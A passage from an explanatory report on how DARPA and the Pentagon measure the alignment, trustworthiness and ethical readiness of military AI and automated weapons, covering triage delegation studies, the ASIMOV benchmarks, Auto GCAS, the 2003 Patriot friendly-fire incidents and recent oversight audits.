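| Trust, one attribute | r = .22, p = .002 | 189, from 63 people |
| Trust, several attributes | r = .23, p < .001 | 256, from 64 people |
| Preference for the aligned AI over the baseline | Odds ratio 2.75, p < .001 | 256 |

Alignment therefore predicted trust, and chance is an unlikely explanation, but the relationship was weak. A correlation of .22 or .23 means that alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The rest may have come from factors such as how trusting each person was or what they thought of the medicine.

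When delegating, participants chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85% of forced choices, matching the program's target for its second phase. This is compatible with the previous, seemingly much weaker result, because a forced choice can turn a small preference into a large majority. If every medic rated the aligned AI at 3.6 out of 5 and the baseline at 3.4, all of them would choose the aligned one.

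A forced choice also has no "neither" option, so a medic who would never hand triage to anyone still has to pick and is then counted as delegating. The 85% figure measures which decision-maker people preferred, but not how many would have used it if they could have kept the decision. Researchers could measure that by adding a third option, "I would decide myself".

### Mixed results from earlier studies

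SoarTech's first full test of the hypothesis examined two attributes, the weight a person gives to saving the most lives and the weight given to patients' later quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust on either attribute. The 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics.

Cohn and colleagues blamed the measurement, saying that about 12 probes per attribute had been too few for a detailed profile and that participants had found the scenarios unclear. In the next study, the team added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries, showed participants the options that the AI had rejected, cut each scenario to six probes, and tried a new way to build profiles from few answers. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent.

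The team then developed another way to score the attributes, based on how a larger group had answered the same questions. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust on both attributes. The new method may well be better, but the researchers adopted it after seeing a disappointing result, so they need to confirm the improvement with new participants.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment without profiles, reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*. They asked 263 civilians with no medical training to make triage choices, then showed each participant a fictional decision-maker who made the same kind of choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = .02), but the correlations were again small, at .15 among people recruited on Reddit and .22 among those recruited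 on Mechanical Turk.

The experiment also varied whether participants saw an explanation. None of the effects of explanation was statistically significant, and in the estimates, removing explanations reduced trust more among people who disagreed with the decision than among people who agreed. These figures don't support Smith and colleagues' conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision.

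*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article about decisions such as medical triage, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. On balance, people seem to prefer decision-makers who choose as they would, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure alignment and ask about trust.

### The second phase

DARPA originally planned to move from small-unit triage to mass casualties. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the program also took on cybersecurity when its second phase began in April 2025. In cybersecurity, the competing values are confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, a defender who disconnects a hacked server protects its secrets, but the unit loses a system it may need that hour.

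Algorithms in this phase have to balance several attributes that may conflict. Kitware added software that predicts which attributes matter in a given case, so that, for example, a medic's loyalty to her unit has no influence when both patients are strangers. In the medical work, McVay and colleagues report that the steered AI matched profiles of four attributes, taken from real participants, significantly better than the baseline did, and that the advantage held for different language models. DARPA does not appear to have published results from the cybersecurity work by early December 2026.

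Kitware describes the phase's main target in two ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes it as a rise from 60% to 85% in how often people prefer the aligned algorithm to a baseline, which fits DARPA's original call. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as a rise in the share of human decisions delegated to AI. The second target would be far more ambitious, because a medic could always prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline and still not delegate any decisions to it.

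British military medics tried the method in October 2025 at bases in Colchester and Brize Norton. The UK defense ministry's laboratory, Dstl, describes the trials in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The medics answered desktop scenarios and worked through a simulated disaster in virtual reality. They then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" who was either aligned with them or not, and learned only afterwards that this medic was an AI. Dstl has not described the results.

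### When is delegation wise?

DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as AI that people are "willing to trust" without being "foolish to do so". The delegation question measures only willingness, which can be misplaced, as a pilot's trust can. Willingness still matters because a tool can't help casualties if medics refuse to use it, and Dstl argues that more confident delegation could get large groups of casualties treated faster.

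One reason is that a good decision depends on more than values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that deciding rationally whether to delegate requires weighing an agent's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. In a made-up example, machine A shares the medic's priorities in 90% of cases but misreads the injuries in 30%, while machine B shares her priorities in 70% of cases and misreads the injuries in 5%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, A gets both the priorities and the injuries right in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of cases and B in 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5%, so B is slightly better even though it shares her priorities less often.

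McVay and colleagues describe their goal as AI "beyond competence", which assumes that the machine is already medically competent. It is reasonable to establish competence before studying values, but the study varied only how well the decision-makers' values matched. Even when there is no right answer about whom to treat first, there is usually one about who is bleeding. Researchers could therefore test for unwise delegation by having an aligned machine make a clear medical error, such as missing signs of internal bleeding, and recording how many medics still delegate to it.

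A machine that shares a person's values can also share that person's faults. In the bombing case from Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, the unsteered model treats the bomber because the abdominal wound is more urgent. The model steered toward moral judgment treats the victim because the bomber meant to harm people. In another of their scenarios, the rules of engagement require the medic to treat American and other casualties neutrally. The unsteered model follows the rules and treats an enemy, while the model steered toward in-group bias picks a soldier from the medic's own unit because of "closer group affiliation". The alignment score counts both steered decisions as successes. The First Geneva Convention lets armed forces prioritize the wounded only for urgent medical reasons, so either steered decision could be unlawful in a war.

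Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that personalization could amplify bias, for example against patients with severe disabilities, and argue that medical doctrine should limit personalization. Engineers could enforce that limit by having software rule out forbidden choices first and match the medic's values only among those that remain. Researchers would then need to repeat the delegation study with the limited system, because medics with strong biases might trust it less.

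The program's researchers also argue that a machine can improve on the person it copies. Shortland, who worked on the SoarTech studies, points out in Neuroscience News' *Looking To AI for Decision-Making in Extreme Situations* that tiredness, hunger and stress distort human judgment. An AI, he says, "can be the best version of a person each time." This argument works for errors that come and go with fatigue, but not for a steady bias, which the machine would repeat in every case. Shortland suggests that dozens of robots could assess the victims of a mass shooting using a model of one doctor's decisions. Those robots would all share that doctor's biases, whereas dozens of human doctors would probably make different mistakes, and some would catch each other's.

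Answers given at a desk may not predict what people do under pressure. McVay and colleagues partly tested this by putting participants in a virtual-reality disaster. The attributes they had measured earlier predicted the order in which participants treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to a threat, though the researchers give no effect sizes. This supports using the questions to measure how medics triage, but it doesn't show whether medics would delegate under pressure. To test that, researchers could give an overloaded medic a button in virtual reality that hands the next patient to the machine, then record when she presses it and whether she takes the patient back.

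Hiding the machine's identity lets researchers separate the effect of the decisions from people's feelings about AI, but those feelings will be present on a real battlefield. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which they were more willing to delegate to an AI. Adding a second group of participants who know which decision-maker is the machine would show how much of the effect remains.

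Kitware's account of the second phase calls for "human-off-the-loop delegation", but its *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) says that AI in high-stakes settings should have a human in the loop who can always override it. If a medic keeps that power, her willingness to delegate matters less than whether she notices a bad decision in time. An aligned machine could make bad decisions harder to notice, because its mistakes would tend to look like choices she would have made herself.

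## Can a machine's readiness for ethical decisions be scored?

In the Moment judges a machine by how closely it resembles a particular person. Researchers can also judge a machine against existing written rules, such as the laws of war. Roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech built software on this basis in the 2000s, with money from the Army Research Office. DARPA's ASIMOV program, which announced its contracts in December 2024, tries to derive a score from such rules.

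### The ethical governor

Arkin's group called its software an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The software sits between the part of a drone that decides to attack and the part that releases the weapon, and it can veto the attack. Its rules are logical statements, one of which forbids an attack if the drone has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. It stores rules from the laws of war permanently and rules for a single mission temporarily.

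The governor takes each proposed attack through three steps:

1. It checks that no active rule forbids the attack.
2. It checks that at least one active rule requires the attack. Permission alone is not enough.
3. It searches for a weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it blocks the attack.

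The researchers tested the governor on a simulated drone, which they set to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but could kill people in the taxi.

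These tests showed that the software applied its rules as written. The researchers had made up the figures for the weapons' effects and for acceptable harm. They also assumed that the drone could reliably tell fighters from civilians, which may be the hardest part of the job. In the funeral test, the governor relied on a rule about landmarks and did not have to recognize a funeral. That rule would not have applied if the mourners had gathered in an open field.

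A person could also override the governor's rules. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe a companion program, the "responsibility advisor", and discuss the consequences of such overrides.

### Ethics advisers in the URSA program

DARPA's Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy program (URSA) brought in outside advisers at the design stage. The program aimed to identify hostile people quickly in cities full of civilians, according to DARPA's *URSA*. According to Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), a drone would approach an unknown person, give a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and record the response, possibly several times. A human would then receive the recordings and judge how dangerous the person is.

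The advisers met before DARPA had hired any contractors. Philip Root, the program's manager, told Federal Computer Week (2019) that a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics then gave written technical guidance every quarter. Root described a range of possible harm, from a spoken message to a warning shot, and said engineers needed it in a form they could use because "the performers just want a number". *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019) lists four contractors for the first phase, including Soar Technology, which later worked on pilots' trust and on triage.

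Root called the early ethical analysis "absolutely essential", but it is hard to tell what it changed. DARPA does not appear to have published the panel's guidance or compared the design with one made without it. The clearest sign of the panel's influence is the principle that the drone should start gently and hand over to a human as suspicion rises.

One adviser, Paul Scharre, told Defense One that he was more comfortable with software that presents facts than with software that makes judgments. The two are hard to separate in practice. For example, software can report as fact that a woman ignored two warnings, but she may be deaf or not speak the language. If the drone's display marks her in red, the software has already made a judgment. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) later presented URSA and In the Moment as examples of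 how to build ethical and legal advice into a program.

### What ASIMOV asked for

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) calls for measures of how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to act in it. The program funds only benchmarks, not weapons or the algorithms that run them. DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the subject because it considers them the hardest case. The program is unrelated to the robot-safety questions called ASIMOV in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

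DARPA wanted "autonomy readiness levels" for the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which are that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA based the idea on technology readiness levels, a scale dating from the 1970s that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. Bidders had to break each principle into attributes, then behaviors, then observables, which a computer can record. For a weapon that must distinguish civilians from fighters, the observables might include how accurately it identified the target, how close other people were, and how much collateral damage it predicted.

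The call also requires "test ports", which give evaluators information from inside the system. Suppose a drone holds fire when a child walks up to a truck. A test port could show whether the drone held fire because it detected the child or because it lost sight of the truck.

Some of the principles are hard to test this way because they concern what people do, which a record of a simulated flight doesn't show. "Responsible" means that users exercise appropriate judgment and care, and "equitable" means that developers take deliberate steps to reduce bias.

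DARPA set three measures for the benchmarks themselves:

| Measure | Meaning | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of situations that the benchmark can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of slightly varied trials that get the right score | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far engineers can cut the number of inputs and keep most of the coverage | None | Not yet set |

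None of these shows that the benchmark measures ethics. In the call's examples, coverage can mean scoring a situation without an error, and repeatability means giving similar situations the same score. A benchmark that rated every situation 5 out of 10 could score perfectly on both. DARPA refers to the "correct" level, but nobody has a set of correct answers for ethical difficulty to check the scores against. The program relies on government evaluators, advised by a separate group on ethics, law and society, to notice scores that make no sense.

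### Scoring one scene

The most detailed published benchmark is described in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes Kitware, the company that also built algorithms for In the Moment. *REBAR* breaks the five principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviors and 135 observables. One attribute is classifying civilian bystanders and their vehicles. In the paper's example of an observable, a drone passes if it detects a vehicle with a confidence of at least 0.35 in at least half of the camera frames that show it.

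The difficulty of that observable depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. A table converts each of these facts to a rating from 10 to 100, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty of the scene. In the example below, the truck-hunting drone starts at 2,900 meters, about three and a half hours from noon, in light rain and slight fog. The rows change one fact at a time and use the ratings from Diller and colleagues.

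| Change to the scene | Time | Rain | Fog | Altitude | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| The fog becomes very thick | 50 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| The rain becomes heavy | 50 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| The drone descends to 500 meters | 50 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| A school bus parks beside the truck | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Taking the lowest rating keeps testers from claiming too much. A drone that finds the truck in thick fog and light rain has not shown that it can cope with heavy rain, so its pass counts only at the light-rain level. But the lowest rating is a poor measure of difficulty. Thick fog makes the truck much harder to see but leaves the score at 20, so a drone that fails because of the fog appears to have failed an easy test.

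The school bus has no effect because this table covers only the detection of vehicles. Bystanders are covered by other observables, which have their own tables. But a tester who read only the label "ethical difficulty" could easily miss that all four facts here affect how hard the truck is to see, not how hard it is to decide whether to attack it.

Failing a check can raise a drone's readiness score. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and its score is the lowest of these, 30. On a second run it fails the check rated 30. The software drops that check from the calculation, so the score rises to 50, while a separate confidence figure falls to two-thirds. Over both runs the drone averages 40 with 83% confidence. If it had passed every check twice, it would have scored 30 with 100% confidence, so a buyer who compared only the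 scores would choose a drone that failed a check over one that passed them all.

### What the first results show

Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searches for targets such as a mobile radar. They ran the simulation in 215 configurations, varying factors such as the number of civilians and their distance from the target. The drone classified civilians and enemies well and usually completed its mission, but its confidence figure for not marking targets near civilians was low, even in easy scenes. The team concluded that the drone should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

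This result is useful because it separates recognizing civilians from taking them into account. The drone would have passed a test of recognition alone. But the conditions the team lists for engaging a target all concern how sure the drone is of the target, and none mentions bystanders. The benchmark therefore revealed a gap that an engineer could have found by reading the design, and it has not yet been shown to reveal less obvious ones.

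Diller and colleagues also say that simulation can't measure how reliable a hardware kill switch is. A drone could therefore do well on the benchmark even if its operator's stop button did not work. And breaking down the principles takes a lot of work from people who know both robotics and the military task.

### Whose preferences and which weights?

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues on the Lockheed Martin team build a form of assurance case with the claim "the weapon acts ethically" at the top and simulation data at the bottom. They score law and ethics separately. For each principle, a weapon gets a 0 if its proposed use is illegal, a 1 if it meets the minimum that a military lawyer defines, and a higher number if it improves on that minimum. A letter marks ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. In the convoy and taxi scene, which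 the team reuses, a weapon might get "1" for a lawful strike and "1A" if it also takes extra steps to spare the taxi.

This prevents an honorable act from offsetting a weapon's illegal one. The team also scores design and test records before any simulation, so it can assess developers as well as machines. It is less clear what it means for a weapon to be, say, 20% better than legal. The paper reports no test results.

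Saab and MIT look for situations that expose ethical weaknesses by changing scenarios step by step. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, a DARPA-funded paper from MIT and Saab, describe a method that first measures outcomes and then learns which outcomes a stakeholder prefers. A language model stands in for the stakeholder and compares two outcomes at a time. For a power grid, the researchers turned fairness into a measurement of how even the voltage is across the network. They also measured cost, resilience and service to neglected areas. In one test they used

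preference score = service to neglected areas − 0.5 × cost

The method found up to twice as many test cases matching the stated preferences as rival methods did. When the researchers switched from a stakeholder who cared about neglected areas to one who cared about cost, the best design changed from an expensive grid to a cheap one. They tested power grids, firefighting drones and traffic routes, but no weapons, and they take no position on whether any set of preferences is right. For a weapon, the outcomes might be civilian deaths and escaped targets, and someone would still have to decide what number should replace the 0.5.

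Researchers at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, looked for ways to calculate such weights. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) scores a weapon on protecting its own side and on proportionality, which limits civilian harm to what the military gain justifies. It then compares two scenarios, the second more ethically complex than the first. A higher total means that using the weapon in that scenario is more favorable.

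| Basis for the weights | Weight on protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of variation in simulation | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison between the two attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Two methods favor the first scenario and one favors the second, although the weapon and the data are the same. None of the weights measures moral importance. The second method puts 93% of the weight on proportionality because the expert's guess about that attribute was further off. Akay and colleagues want an attribute to count for less if it varies equally in every scenario, but the first method's entropy formula gives such an attribute the most weight.

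Akay and colleagues used synthetic data and assumed that good measures of each ethical attribute already exist. They intend a human commander to choose among the final options, but they add that an autonomous weapon could calculate the weights before deciding whether to fire, with no human input. In that case, the choice between protecting troops and protecting civilians would depend on a statistical formula that no commander had approved for that purpose.

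CoVar, a fourth contractor, represents scenarios and the commander's intent as graphs, an approach its technology chief described to Military Embedded Systems as "a new mathematics of ethics". CoVar uses the same simulator as Kitware's team, so anything the simulator leaves out could be missing from both benchmarks.

DARPA has published little about the program, and its program page, *ASIMOV*, gives aims but no results. The call planned a 12-month phase followed by an optional second phase of the same length, which would be ending around now. As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have announced the second phase or published any coverage or repeatability scores.

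### The case against a score

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to try to score a machine's readiness for ethical decisions. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. That is a good reason not to call a machine virtuous, but testers can use a benchmark to count its strikes near civilians without deciding whether it has moral character.

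A more practical worry is that a number gives authority to a contested judgment. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who applied for an ASIMOV contract, feared that soldiers would say they had killed someone "because the computer told me to". The reversed rankings from New South Wales show how this could happen. A commander who saw only 9.94 against 8.92 would not know that another reasonable-looking formula produced the opposite ranking. Benchmarks could reduce this risk by reporting a separate result for each behavior, as Kitware's team does, and by showing how the ranking changes with the weights.

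Critics also object that the institution being judged supplies the values it is judged by. The contractors include the weapons makers RTX and Lockheed Martin, and a philosopher from a rejected team compared this to a headline in a satirical newspaper. DARPA defines military operational values as the principles that guide military personnel, and makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the program. DARPA also decides what to do with the outside ethics group's advice. A benchmark built this way can show that a weapon breaks military rules but not that the rules are wrong. The objection is weaker where the rules come from the Geneva Conventions, which nearly every country has accepted.

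A machine can pass a test, such as one about a funeral in an open field, by following a rule that happens to give the right answer but doesn't reflect why it is right. This matters little in situations that resemble the test, but it could be disastrous in new ones. Testers can partly guard against this by using test ports and by changing one fact at a time, such as where the mourners stand.

The best reply to these objections is that testers already have to approve or reject weapons, and the directive on autonomous weapons gives them no way to measure human judgment. The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted in DARPA's announcement that "we don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. Deane-Peter Baker,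 who leads the New South Wales project, said in the ASU News article *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* that international debate had stayed general, while this work would evaluate particular systems.

An explicit scoring method is also easier to challenge. Anyone who reads the table for detecting vehicles can object that thick fog should raise the score, and the team can change the rule. But critics need to see the tables and weights to do this. DARPA promised in 2024 that the work would be public and the tools open to everyone, but its earlier call for proposals had said that contractors would probably need its permission before publishing anything.

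## Have these measures shaped the weapons in use?

The armed services, not DARPA, set the requirements a weapon must meet before troops use it, and they have adopted research measures unevenly. The clearest success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 when the jet is about to hit the ground. It came from a research project the Air Force ran with Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Swedish air force.

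Auto GCAS is a run-time monitor for the pilot's mistakes, meant to prevent accidents in which the aircraft is working properly. A pilot may black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or start pulling out of a dive too late. As the U.S. Air Force's *Keeping the warfighter safe* explains, the software continuously predicts whether the jet will hit the terrain and automatically flies a recovery maneuver when a crash is imminent.

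### Why avoiding the crash came last

The engineers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm. The system may move the aircraft only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It must not interrupt a mission, even one that involves flying very low.
3. Avoid collisions.

Recovering the aircraft is the system's purpose, but *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* defends ranking it last, below preventing nuisance activations, which are those the pilot didn't need. A pilot who keeps losing the controls during attack runs will probably switch the system off, which would leave it unable to prevent a crash.

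The second and third requirements conflict, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a diving jet needs 1,000 feet of height to pull out. If engineers add a 200-foot margin for errors in the terrain map, the system takes over at 1,200 feet. Pilots on practice runs usually pull out at 1,500 feet, before the system takes over. A 600-foot margin would make it take over at 1,600 feet and interrupt those runs. To choose the margin well, engineers need to know how pilots fly as well as how the jet performs.

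In 1998 the testers therefore flew 29 flights and more than 350 test maneuvers, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides, to find out whether the system prevented crashes and whether it interfered with normal missions. A later test flight went from Edwards Air Force Base to Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. The pilot flew low to try to provoke needless "fly-ups", then repeated the situations that typically cause F-16 crashes. In the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, a Lockheed engineer who was on board says he saw the jet kick up dirt from the desert floor without a needless fly-up. By 2009 the test jet had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots, including one in 1995 that saved the jet.

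Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, so the Auto-GCAS team at first let them override the automatic ground collision avoidance system at any time. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* reports that extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. A disoriented pilot may confidently pull the stick the wrong way, and an override that always worked could cancel the recovery the pilot needs.

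The Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014, and by mid-2019 it credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. The F-35 program office expected the system to prevent more than 26 crashes over the life of the F-35 fleet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The F-16 figure is much better evidence than this forecast because it comes from real flights.

Pilots also came to trust Auto GCAS without anyone inferring that trust from their heart rates. Test pilots came to accept the system because it rarely bothered them, it recovered the jet much as they would have, and training showed them that it worked. Engineers can change all of these things, but they can't tell from a trust score what to fix.

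But avoiding the ground was an unusually easy problem to measure. The ground stays where the map shows it, everyone agrees that hitting it is an error, and one maneuver usually prevents a collision. Development still took more than two decades, and systems that choose targets have none of these advantages.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses to shoot down missiles and aircraft. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado bomber returning from a mission, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. SpaceNews recounts that another battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later. The following week, in the second fatal accident, a Patriot missile struck a US Navy jet.

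The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, so the battery was formally under human control, but they had little basis for making that decision. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that they had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile. Patriot's computers classify each object and display the classification as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who used the icon to check the computer was therefore mostly checking the computer's classification against itself. The system also sends friendly aircraft a coded signal asking them to identify themselves, but this safeguard failed for the Tornado.

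Training made a veto even less likely. A Defense Science Board task force, which spent August 2003 to June 2004 studying Patriot's performance, found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design.

The crews in Iraq faced few missile attacks. According to the task force's count, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, allied aircraft made 41,000 flights in the first 30 days, and there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. The table compares that period with a hypothetical heavy attack and assumes that the software recognizes every enemy missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a threat.

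| | Invented heavy attack | Iraq, first 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 900 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 1,000 | 41,000 |
| False alarms | 1 | 41 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99.9% | 18% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but a crew that trusts every alarm is almost always right in the first and usually wrong in the second. Patriot's real error rate was much lower than one in 1,000. The three known incidents amount to about one for every 14,000 flights, though many of those flights probably never came near a battery. Even so, there was one mistake for every three missile attacks. A test that reports only accuracy would not reveal this problem, because how often an alarm is right also depends on how many aircraft are in the sky for each missile.

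Commanders could have controlled that risk with a rule set in advance. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all. The allies controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it was theirs. If Patriot could not distinguish planes from missiles, he said, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

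The Defense Science Board still called Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". That may be a fair verdict on missile defense, but the number of missiles intercepted doesn't measure how safe allied pilots were flying nearby. Friendly fire also remains a problem. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

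### Automation bias and blame

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Researchers can measure it by giving one group of operators an aid that is sometimes wrong and another group no aid. If the first group makes more mistakes on the cases the aid gets wrong, the difference is the effect of the bias.

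The Patriot crews had been taught something close to automation bias as correct procedure, but it is hard to say how much this contributed to the Tornado's loss. The crew had 60 seconds, an icon and no reply to the coded signal, so even if they had distrusted the software, they might have had no good evidence that the object was a friendly plane. Hawley worked on air defense systems as an Army psychologist for more than 35 years. The think tank that published his report, *Patriot Wars* (2017), attributes the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures, and warning crews about automation bias would have addressed only some of these.

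In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organizations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Designers, managers and software make most of the decisions, but the operator is at the controls when something goes wrong. Investigators can nearly always find a moment when the operator could have acted, so it is easy to call the accident human error, even if the operator had little real chance to prevent it.

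The Tornado case only partly fits Elish's argument. A senior British defence source pointed to human intervention when the Royal Air Force published its inquiry, but the failed identification system also made the headlines, and the American task force examined much more than the crew's actions. The argument is still a good reason to distrust an untested override. If the operator can't use it in time, the override adds little safety, and the operator can still be blamed.

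### What the 2026 audit found

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its effort to put its 2020 ethical principles for AI into practice. A 2021 memo set out six tenets covering matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the results on October 14, 2026.

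GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports 378 known uses of AI in the department. Officials thought the number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The division responsible for the tenets had authority to employ ten people, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. During that gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems that the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

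GAO also surveyed ten parts of the military about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. Four officials said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations.

Ten projects can't represent 378, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The four projects also did not break a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The answers about monitoring are probably the most worrying for human control, because people can't correct a fielded system if they don't notice that it has started to fail.

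The number of unfinished tasks is a limited measure of progress on human control. One of the first tasks the department completed was to have each of its parts name or hire someone to lead the work. Such appointments are useful and easy to count, but the department could finish all 64 tasks without ever measuring how quickly an operator can stop a drone.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem, but had carried out neither by October 22. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set different priorities in a January speech, saying that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In his AI strategy that month, he told the department to measure how new AI affects missions. That could encourage better tests if avoiding friendly fire counted as part of the mission, but a commander under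 pressure for speed might count only the targets struck.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees realistic testing of weapons before the services field them. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink. His Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says a review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

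GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 in January 2026. The team for land warfare had 19 posts before the order and five in January. Over the same period, while its civilian posts fell by about half, the office cut the list of programs it oversees by about a third, from 265 to 173, for several reasons.

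Cutting duplicated work is a reasonable aim, and GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. But the staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented flaws. These staff have an interest in saying so, because their office had just lost half its posts. GAO does not cite a weapon that reached troops with such a flaw, but an undocumented flaw would be hard to cite.

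The gap is widest for weapons on the services' fast track for rapid prototyping and fielding. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the services could choose the fast track to avoid some realistic tests. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would give the office additional work on autonomous weapons.

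### What the testing rules cover

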